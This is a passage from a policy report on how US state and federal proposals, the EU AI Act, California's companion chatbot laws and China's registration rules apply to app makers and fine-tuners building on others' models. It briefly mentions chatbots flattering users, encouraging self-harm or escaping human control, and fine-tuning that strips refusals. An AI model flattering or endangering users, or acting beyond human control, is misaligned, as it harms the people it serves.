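If the large lab's safety framework leads it to train its model to refuse dangerous requests, the wrapper's users benefit too, because they use the same weights. Good security for the weights protects everyone, including people who have never heard of the lab.

The published documents can also help the wrapper company choose a model. A transparency report must list intended uses and general restrictions, so before signing a contract, the maker of a homework helper could find out that a model wasn't intended for children. Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, expected most New York businesses to notice the original law mainly through checks on their suppliers. A careful customer might ask for the lab's framework as it would ask for a security certificate, although the law doesn't require customers to do so.

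Incident reports offer less. If the assistant carried out a catastrophic cyberattack with no human supervision, the lab would have to report it, but only after finding out. The wrapper company has no duty to tell the lab or the state, although any member of the public may send the state a report. If a cloud host doesn't share the conversations with the lab, the lab may find out late or not at all. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when the developer has determined that an incident occurred or has learned enough to reasonably believe that one did.

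The reports are also exempt from public records laws. The public will instead get anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A parent couldn't use these summaries to find out whether a particular app had been involved.

The lab must assess its model for catastrophic risk, but none of the three laws requires anyone, including the wrapper company, to test the finished product with the instructions, tools and audience it will have in use. A lab could comply with all three laws without seeing an app company's instructions, which made a large difference in the MinorBench experiment.

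The laws' harm thresholds are also too high to cover most accidents with consumer products. If a homework helper encouraged one child to hurt herself, this would not be a catastrophic risk. It usually wouldn't be a critical safety incident either, since an injury to one person counts only if it results from tampering with the weights or losing control of the model. A company building a wrapper could also choose a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, in which case its users might not get even the indirect protection.

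The child's family could still sue under ordinary law, because all three acts leave existing rights and remedies in place. New York's act also allows a large developer to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. If the harm came through a wrapper, the developer could readily blame the company that built it.

California's legislators said in their findings that they aimed to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation. This is a sensible way to limit a law about catastrophes, but it gives no reason to think that someone else is checking the products the law leaves out.

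### Federal drafts and the state laws they would override

Members of Congress have proposed national rules that also focus on developers. For wrappers, the more important part of these proposals may be preemption, where federal law overrides state law. Congress could leave deployers out of its own rules and still override the state rules that apply to them.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Section 121 would bar states and cities from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the ban would exempt laws on using or deploying AI. The ban would cover California's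 AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* similarly concludes that the draft could override all three state frontier laws but would leave in place generally applicable laws and state laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots. The homework helper would therefore keep whatever state duties it had. Its users might lose the indirect protection of the state frontier laws, but they would gain any protection from the federal law's requirements for the developer. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that these requirements include audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. If the law firm's reading is right, the article's headline overstates the effect on consumer protection.

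The line between development and use is hardest to draw for fine-tuners. If "development" includes further training of someone else's model, states could not write rules specifically for fine-tuners during those three years. Unless the federal rules also covered them, fine-tuners would have no AI-specific duties as developers under federal or state law.

Obernolte, Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, then backed a narrower bill. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925, would set duties that vary with the developer's size. They include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors want uniform national standards on these subjects to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The state frontier laws are the obvious candidates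 for preemption because they cover the same subjects. None of the listed duties resembles an age check or another rule for deployers, but the bill's reach would depend on the wording of its preemption clause.

Senate negotiators were drafting a third proposal that could go further. It would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on the talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would apply only to the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September,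 so it was unclear whether the bill would override only laws on frontier developers or also rules for chatbots.

The sponsors argue for leaving out deployers mostly on the basis of size. Franklin said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and wanted to concentrate on a handful of companies. The White House separates development from use for a different reason. In its framework for Congress, it calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, and argues that states should therefore not regulate it. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). On this view, the federal rules leave out wrappers because states can deal with them.

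That argument works only if states keep the power to act. A rule that an app must check its users' ages fairly clearly regulates use. But if a state required that any model offered to children be trained to give fewer harmful answers, a developer could argue that the state was regulating development. The same White House framework would also preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", a phrase companies could use against many rules for deployers.

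Within days of the June draft's release, Tech Times reported opposition from labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but thought Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

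These objections mainly concern how much Congress should demand of developers and how much state authority it should preempt. Stronger audits and a power to block releases would not require anyone to test a homework helper. Narrower preemption would help its users more, because states could still write rules for the product itself.

California and New York can accept federal incident reporting in place of state reporting if the federal requirements are at least as strict. Illinois can accept compliance with federal rules in place of compliance with its whole act, but only if those rules include equivalent independent audits. Congress could override all three state laws without meeting these conditions.

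## The EU AI Act: when an app maker or fine-tuner becomes a provider

Unlike the American frontier laws, the European Union's AI Act has duties for companies that only build products on someone else's model, because it regulates models separately from finished products, which it calls AI systems. Its scope clause, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists providers of AI systems separately from providers of general-purpose models. A company can therefore have duties for its app even if it has none for the underlying model.

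### Providers and deployers

SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* defines a provider as anyone who develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, even for free. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "deployer", so under the Act the company that sells the homework helper is a provider, and a school that adopts it is a deployer.

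The EU's rules for models start at much less compute than the American ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

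The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

| Company | Duties for the model | Duties for the finished product |
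|---|---|---|
| Developer with its own chatbot | Yes | Yes, as provider |
| Wrapper | Usually none | Yes, as provider |
| Reseller of API access | Probably none | None, unless it also offers a finished product |
| Fine-tuner that used up to a third of the original compute | Normally none | Only if it offers a finished product |
| Fine-tuner that used more than a third | Yes | Only if it offers a finished product |
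| School that adopts an app | None | Those of a deployer |

Resellers don't fit these categories well. If a developer uploads its model to another company's repository, the Commission still considers the developer the provider, which suggests that a company that only passes on access is not one. The Act's separate role for distributors covers systems, so a reseller that sells only API access to a model doesn't qualify. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that the Act "barely contemplates" platforms that host large numbers of models, although they could be important for monitoring risk. A reseller that puts its own chat window on top of the model is easier to classify, because it then provides a system.

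In one situation, a wrapper company can become the provider of a model it did not train. Suppose a developer supplies a model in Canada and clearly forbids its use in the EU, but a Canadian company builds an app with the model and sells the app in France. Under the guidelines, the app company is the model's provider and would have to summarise training data it has probably never seen. If the developer had not clearly excluded the EU, the developer would be the provider.

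An app company that moves abroad may still be covered by the Act, which applies to foreign providers if people in the EU use their system's output. The law firm Slaughter and May's briefing *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators wanted to stop companies from sending data abroad for processing and bringing the results back. The firm worries that one AI-generated picture shared on social media could bring a foreign provider under the Act. The Commission has said that incidental or unauthorised use should not be enough on its own, but it is unclear how a provider would prove that the use was unauthorised.

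### One third of the original compute

Fine-tuning can create a new model under the Act, but the Act sets no threshold for how much fine-tuning that takes. The European Commission says in its guidelines that a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

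Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold for a company that modifies it to count as a model provider is then a third of that, or 10²⁵. A tutoring company trains the model further with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 33% of the original amount. This is just below the threshold, so the company normally has no duties as a model provider. If it sells a tutoring app that uses the new version, it still has duties as the provider of that app.

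A competitor uses 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations, or 33.7% of the original model's training compute, and becomes the provider of its version. With 2% less compute, it would have had no model duties. The original model posed systemic risk, so the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The competitor must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model.

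The obligations are lighter if the original model didn't pose systemic risk. A company that used 2.1 × 10²³ operations to modify a model trained with 6 × 10²³ would also become a provider, but would only have to document its own changes, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and summarise that data. A company based outside the EU would also need a representative there, unless an open-source exemption applied.

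Many developers don't publish their training compute. A modifier that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it has to use a fixed line instead:

- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original poses systemic risk, which is a third of 10²⁵
- about 3.3 × 10²² operations for other general-purpose models, which is a third of 10²³

These figures are stricter than the ordinary rule when the original model was trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²³ operations respectively, so a developer's secrecy can give its customers duties they would otherwise not have. The tutoring company in the example above, which used 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, would be well over the threshold if the developer had kept its compute secret and nobody could estimate it.

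It can also be unclear who modified a model, because many companies fine-tune through the developer's API and never hold the weights. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment and say that control over the weights may be an important factor. The developer might therefore remain responsible for a version it trained on a customer's instructions.

The fine-tuner that stayed outside California's law, after adding 10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, is also well outside the EU's model rules. It would need to add about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations to become a provider. Someone fine-tuning a smaller model would reach the EU threshold with much less compute.

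### Small modifications that change the risk

The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Training compute *C* is roughly proportional to the number of parameters *N* multiplied by the amount of training data *D*. A company that trains the same model further doesn't usually change *N*, so

*C*(modification) / *C*(original) ≈ *D*(modification) / *D*(original)

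In ordinary training, a modifier therefore crosses the rule's threshold by using more than a third as much data as the original developer. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the threshold is about 5 trillion. What the data teaches doesn't affect the calculation, so a small set of examples that trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests counts for less than a huge collection of recipes.

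A typical fine-tuning run would have to use more than thirty times as much compute to reach the threshold at which a fine-tuner becomes a provider. This is a serious weakness, because even a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

One reason the Commission holds those who make large changes to a model responsible is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller changes and should plan for them. That makes sense when a developer runs its own fine-tuning service and can check what customers do with it. The developer of an open-weight model can foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals, but can't repair copies people have already downloaded. If the original model was below the systemic-risk threshold, its developer may never have had to assess these dangers.

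The guidelines might also allow the Commission to act against a small but dangerous modification. Compute is only an indicator, the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and the Commission says it will always need to assess individual cases. But the Commission's *General FAQ* tells companies that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one third of the original compute. A company that relied on this would have a good defence. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

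The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the one-third criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The rule is easy to apply when the figure for the original model's training compute is available, and it spares thousands of small companies from paperwork, but it is a poor way to find the ones that have made a model more dangerous.

Slaughter and May point to a similar problem with distillation, in which a company trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". The student can acquire many of the teacher's abilities, but the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. A capable student can therefore stay below the systemic-risk threshold.

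### How Article 25 creates new providers

The Act's heaviest product duties apply to high-risk systems, and a company can take on these duties even if it barely changes a model. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

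The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and make sure that it is accurate and robust. Before selling the system, it must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets these requirements. Under Article 25, another company can take over the role of provider in any of three ways:

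- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can assign the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Taken together, these changes are probably substantial,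 so the retailer would become the provider and need a new assessment.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use a vendor-supplied setting to lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, or the vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. The classification depends largely on how broadly the vendor wrote its original assessment, since a change it planned for isn't substantial. Describing more uses and updates at the start is more work for the vendor but can save its customers a lot of trouble.

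In another of Schnurr's examples, a company builds a wrapper that sends job descriptions and CVs, with a prepared set of instructions, through an API to a general-purpose system and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a high-risk purpose, even though it hasn't changed the model's weights. A page of instructions for ranking job applicants would bring a company under the high-risk rules, even though a company that retrained a model with 30% of its original compute would have no obligations as a model provider under the one-third rule.

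The homework helper is in education, one of the listed areas, but that alone doesn't make it high-risk. The listed purposes include evaluating what students have learned, so an app that marks pupils' tests for a school is probably covered, while one that explains fractions probably isn't. If the company built the marking app itself, it would be the system's provider from the start, regardless of Article 25.

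It is less clear when someone using a general assistant becomes a provider of a high-risk system. Personnel staff may rank applicants by hand but ask a chatbot to summarise the CVs. Teachers may use one to write sample answers and then mark exams themselves. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. The Act has an exception for systems that don't pose a significant risk, such as those intended only for preparatory work. A provider decides whether the exception applies but has to document its reasoning, and a regulator can overrule it.

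Article 25 also assumes that some company decides what a system is for. But an AI agent with access to an organisation's files and software might start doing work that counts as high-risk even though no one chose that purpose. Schnurr thinks the article fits such systems poorly and that the Commission may need to clarify who is responsible.

He also describes a hospital that connects four separately assessed systems. One supplier improves its estimates of patients' surgical risk, a change it had planned for in its assessment. A second system uses those estimates to decide when to warn staff that a patient is getting worse, and its warnings become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. No company has made a substantial modification, yet the risk to patients has changed. Bank regulators worry about similar dangers from combinations, but here the combination spans several companies.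 CERRE's research on these questions had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answers.

### What suppliers must pass on

A company that becomes a provider under Article 25 may know very little about the system it is now responsible for. Slaughter and May call this "a degree of legal fiction", because many of a provider's duties require knowledge or control that a customer doesn't have.

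The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to make the original provider's duty to help more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must hand over adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A large developer could put this prohibition in its standard terms, and a customer that ignored it would then have all the duties of a provider without any right to the original provider's help under this rule.

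The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Free open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even if they are free and open source. The 2026 amendments allow fines for breaking either set of duties.

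Agreements of this kind are easiest when a product has one supplier. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that gets a model from a cloud host and fine-tunes it on data from a third firm. The company's contract is with the host, so it may have no direct claim on the model's developer. An agent might also call a search engine or another web service whose owner may not know that the service is now part of a high-risk system. Suppliers that find their duties too uncertain may refuse to serve customers with high-risk systems, including those in medicine.

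App companies outside the high-risk areas can't rely on these rules. They can still get the documentation that the Act requires model providers to prepare for companies building on their models, unless the open-source exemption applies. The maker of a homework helper can learn from it what the model can do, but nobody has to test the model in that app.

### Chatbots and generated text

The Act's transparency rules affect wrappers more directly. Under Article 50, the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* notes that the article applies to systems rather than models, so it covers companies whose apps use someone else's model.

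*Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, a briefing by the Irish law firm William Fry, lists several disclosures that the European Commission considers insufficient on their own, including a notice buried in the terms and conditions and a vague reference to an "assistant". A homework app whose only disclosure was the phrase "your maths assistant" would therefore fall short. The Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) in July 2026. The guidelines were to become applicable only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages, but the duty in the Act didn't depend on their adoption.

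Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Images can carry a hidden watermark and signed data about their origin, but plain text is much harder to mark. One method slightly changes which words the model produces, but a wrapper company usually can't do this without the developer's help.

App companies have the legal duty to mark AI output, so they ask model developers for marking tools. Slaughter and May report that Anthropic has added text watermarking to its models worldwide, though Anthropic also has its own products to mark. Bank regulators tried to influence apps through their banks, but here, unusually, a rule for finished products has given developers a reason to change their models without placing a direct duty on the models. The Commission has made an exception for texts of up to 200 tokens, which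 would cover many of a maths tutor's replies.

### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's amendments delayed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Article 25 has therefore yet to affect companies that rebrand or adapt high-risk systems.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| The Act's original bans | Mainly providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
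| Duties for general-purpose models | Model providers, including fine-tuners above the one-third line | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Providers of chatbots and similar systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking generated content | Providers of generative systems | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
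| Bans on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for the purposes in Annex III, including Article 25 | Mainly providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for regulated products, including Article 25 | Mainly providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026) confirms the two dates for marking content. The Commission's procedures for evaluating general-purpose models and fining their providers took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

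The delay also gives companies a reason to launch early. A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. A company could release a recruiting tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. For a wrapper, the advantage may not last long, because keeping up with competitors will require replacing the model, which could count as a significant change.

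### A ban for any app on any model

The two new bans cover systems that produce realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The bans apply regardless of compute, revenue or company size. An app that digitally undresses people in photographs is illegal whether its maker trained the model, downloaded it or uses it through an API.

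The bans also cover apps that don't advertise this purpose. The provider of such an app breaks the law if users can predictably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The company behind a general photo editor would therefore have to consider how people might misuse it. Suitable safeguards include filters, limits on use and ways to detect abuse. Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material, so a designer who uses a badly protected photo editor to make advertisements doesn't violate the bans.

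An activity triggers these bans, and it is narrow enough for an app company to know whether it is at risk. The bans don't address a chatbot that gives a child dangerous advice. Compensation for that harm falls under other law, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive.

### Who supervises the app

The Commission supervises all general-purpose models through its AI Office. The AI Office also supervises a finished system if one company or corporate group provides both the system and its model. If an independent company made the system, a national regulator supervises it, even though the AI Office supervises the model inside.

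The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI provides both the app and its model, while a national regulator supervises another company's homework helper that calls the same model. If OpenAI bought that company, supervision would move to the AI Office, even if the app stayed the same. The one-third rule could have a similar effect. A fine-tuner that exceeds the one-third threshold becomes the provider of its own model, so the AI Office would probably supervise its app as well.

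Other regulators keep authority over systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and over certain systems provided by financial institutions, police and border authorities, even if one company made both the model and the system. The AI Office supervises any system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed the model. Its authority over a system's provider doesn't extend to independent customers, so a national regulator would still supervise a school that used ChatGPT.

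Splitting supervision this way lets one office examine how a large developer combines its model and products, much as bank regulators examine a whole bank. But a regulator looking into a wrapper may need information that another regulator or company holds. If a national authority investigating a high-risk system can't get information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days, according to the provision as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. This procedure is for high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover an ordinary homework helper.

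Incident reports may not reach everyone who needs them either. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider of a high-risk system will have to report them to its own regulator. Neither duty requires the two companies to inform each other. The written agreement between a high-risk provider and its suppliers could fill that gap, and Schnurr lists incident reporting among the subjects on which they may need to share information. But the Act doesn't require the maker of an ordinary homework helper to have such an agreement or to report incidents. If the app repeatedly gives children dangerous answers, the model's developer may first learn of it from news coverage.

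## Rules that attach to the service: companion chatbots and China's app registration

Rules triggered by an activity, such as offering a chatbot, can apply directly to a wrapper company even if it has never trained a model. California has rules for anyone who offers a chatbot that can act as a companion, and China requires many companies to register the AI apps they offer with the government.

### Who counts as an operator in California

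The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, places its duties on an "operator", anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that responds in an adaptive, human-like way and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including through human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship over several conversations.

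The companion chatbot law has no threshold for compute, revenue or number of users. Suppose two people sell an app in which a friendly character called Max remembers what each user said last week, and they pay a large lab for every reply. They are the operator because they make Max available, and they would still be the operator if they switched to another lab or an open-weight model. The lab is an operator if its own chatbot meets the definition, but selling API access to Max's makers probably doesn't make it the operator of Max.

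SB 243 leaves out three kinds of product:

- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations, internal research or technical help
- video game characters that can discuss only the game, and not subjects such as self-harm
- stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response

The homework helper may or may not count as a companion chatbot. Tutoring isn't among the exclusions, but an app that explains fractions and keeps no memory of the pupil can hardly sustain a relationship. If it has a name, remembers yesterday's bad mark and asks how the pupil is feeling, a court might well treat it as a companion. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, point out that a system doesn't have to be designed for companionship to qualify, so the definition probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots.

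The app company controls the chatbot's memory and personality, so it can largely decide whether the law applies. If it removes both to escape the law, it also removes much of what worried the legislators. The banks' conduits of 2007, by contrast, avoided capital rules while leaving the banks with the risk.

### What an app company can do by itself

| Duty under SB 243 | What the app company needs | Can it manage without the developer? |
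|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise | A clear notice | Yes |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | A notice in the app | Yes |
| Tell known minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break | A notice and a timer | Yes |
| Keep and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users at risk to a crisis service | A way to detect warning signs and control the replies | Mostly |
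| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions for known minors | Filters and instructions | Mostly |
| Report its protocols and number of crisis referrals to the state every year from July 2027 | Records, and an evidence-based way to measure suicidal thoughts | Yes, perhaps with outside experts |

The self-harm protocol matters most, because an operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without one. Max's makers see every conversation, so they can scan messages for warning signs and show a hotline number even if the model misses them. But the quality of the replies still depends on the model, as the MinorBench results showed. A filter that checks one message at a time would also miss warning signs spread over several, as in the bridge case.

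A company that buys a finished chatbot is in a weaker position than one that writes its own instructions. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that companies that license chatbots "may have limited visibility and control" over how the chatbots work. The company could still count as the operator, so it would need its contract with the vendor to cover whatever it can't change.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. SB 243 doesn't give any agency the power to impose penalties. Operators' annual reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must publish data from them.

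### Adam's Law

In September 2026 California added much more detailed rules for children in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Eichen and Leong explain that an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Another California law requires operating systems to collect users' ages and send apps an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. Max's makers therefore get help with age checks from the operating system's developer and need none from the model's developer. The age bracket may not be available in a web browser, so they will need another method there. Asking users to state their own age would not be enough under the state's proposed regulations.

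An operator that excludes children has few other duties under Adam's Law. From July 2027, an operator that admits them must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), it must also turn off long-term memory and push notifications by default, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or using excessive flattery.

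Some of these duties depend more on the developer than SB 243's do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), which analyzes an earlier draft of the bill, traces flattery to the stage of training in which developers use human feedback to make a model helpful. An app company can instruct the model not to flatter and can test the result, but it usually can't retrain it.

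A new version that "materially changes its functionality or performance" is a substantial modification and requires a risk assessment. If the lab replaces the model behind its API, Max's makers may need to repeat their assessment because of a change they didn't make. Adam's Law doesn't require the lab to warn them or help with the tests, so they would have to secure both by contract, and a two-person company has little power to negotiate with a large lab.

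The law requires independent audits to start by 2029, but operators with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt until 2032. SB 53 uses the same figure but includes affiliates' revenue, which this exemption doesn't mention, so a large group might be able to delay audits by running its chatbot through a small subsidiary.

The two chatbot laws also leave a gap in early 2027. Adam's Law removes SB 243's duties towards known minors on 1 January, but most of the replacement duties do not start until 1 July. As the text reads, California would have no rule requiring break reminders for those six months, though the self-harm protocol would still apply to users of all ages.

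### Definitions in other states

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states that had enacted such laws by mid-2026 but names only eleven: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill. All the enacted laws require reminders that the chatbot is AI and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

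Five states require a reminder every three hours for all users, while California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require this only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. An app company could meet all these timing rules by adopting the Connecticut and Washington schedule everywhere. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) suggests that unclear differences between laws may push companies towards the strictest standard.

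Differences in who the laws cover are harder to deal with. Washington's definition resembles California's, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). New York's 2025 law is slightly narrower because it also refers to whether a chatbot retains a user's history and starts unprompted conversations, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. MultiState reports that in several states a chatbot counts as a companion only if it asks personal or emotional questions unprompted. A homework helper that remembers its pupils and chats warmly, but never asks about their lives, might therefore be a companion in California but not in those states.

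California's law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, so Max's makers can't escape the law by calling Max a study aid. But such a broad definition makes it harder for other companies to know whether the law covers them, as does the economic test for a true lender. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, predicts that a shop could unintentionally meet Washington's definition just by giving its chatbot a personality that builds brand loyalty.

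Newer laws also regulate how companies design their chatbots. Laws in Oregon and Washington regulate features that keep people using a chatbot (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Both take effect on 1 January 2027, as does a second New York law, signed in October 2026, which bans twelve categories of unsafe features for minors. The New York law also requires more than one method of checking age, including at least one that doesn't depend on a government identity document (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The state's attorney general will enforce it (Associated Press, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

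### China's two tracks

China's rules cover a much wider range of services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They define a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer these services, including through an API. Both a developer that sells access to its model and a company that builds an app on that model can therefore be providers.

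A provider is responsible for generated content as if it had produced it, and must take steps to keep minors from becoming dependent on the service. If the provider finds illegal content, it must stop generating that content, report it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. A wrapper company can block a reply, but it normally needs the model's developer to do the training.

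Before launch, some providers also have to go through an official procedure, which depends on whose model they use:

- **Filing.** A company that offers a service with its own model completes a security assessment and files the service with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.
- **Registration.** A company whose app directly calls a model that someone has already filed registers the app with the local branch of the regulator.

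Registration is lighter because the model has already been through the national process. The word "directly" suggests a company that fine-tunes a filed model may need to file its own version, however much compute it used. That would be much stricter than the EU's one-third rule, though simpler to apply.

Both procedures apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which shows that the system exists partly to control political speech. It is unclear whether that phrase covers a maths tutor that lets pupils talk only to the model. Like California's "social needs", the phrase gives regulators some discretion.

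A launched app must display, prominently or on its product details page, the name of the filed model it uses and the model's official filing or launch number. A parent could find out whose model is behind a homework helper, which usually isn't possible in the United States or Europe. If a model proved dangerous, the regulator could also look for the registered apps that depend on it. Williams and colleagues wanted better evidence of harm from modified models, and a record linking products to models would be a good start toward collecting it.

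| Period | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| January and February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March and April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| Total | 868 | 530 |

The figures to the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The later figures come from official notices, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its summary for March and April. The totals are sums of new entries, so they would be too high if the regulator had removed any.

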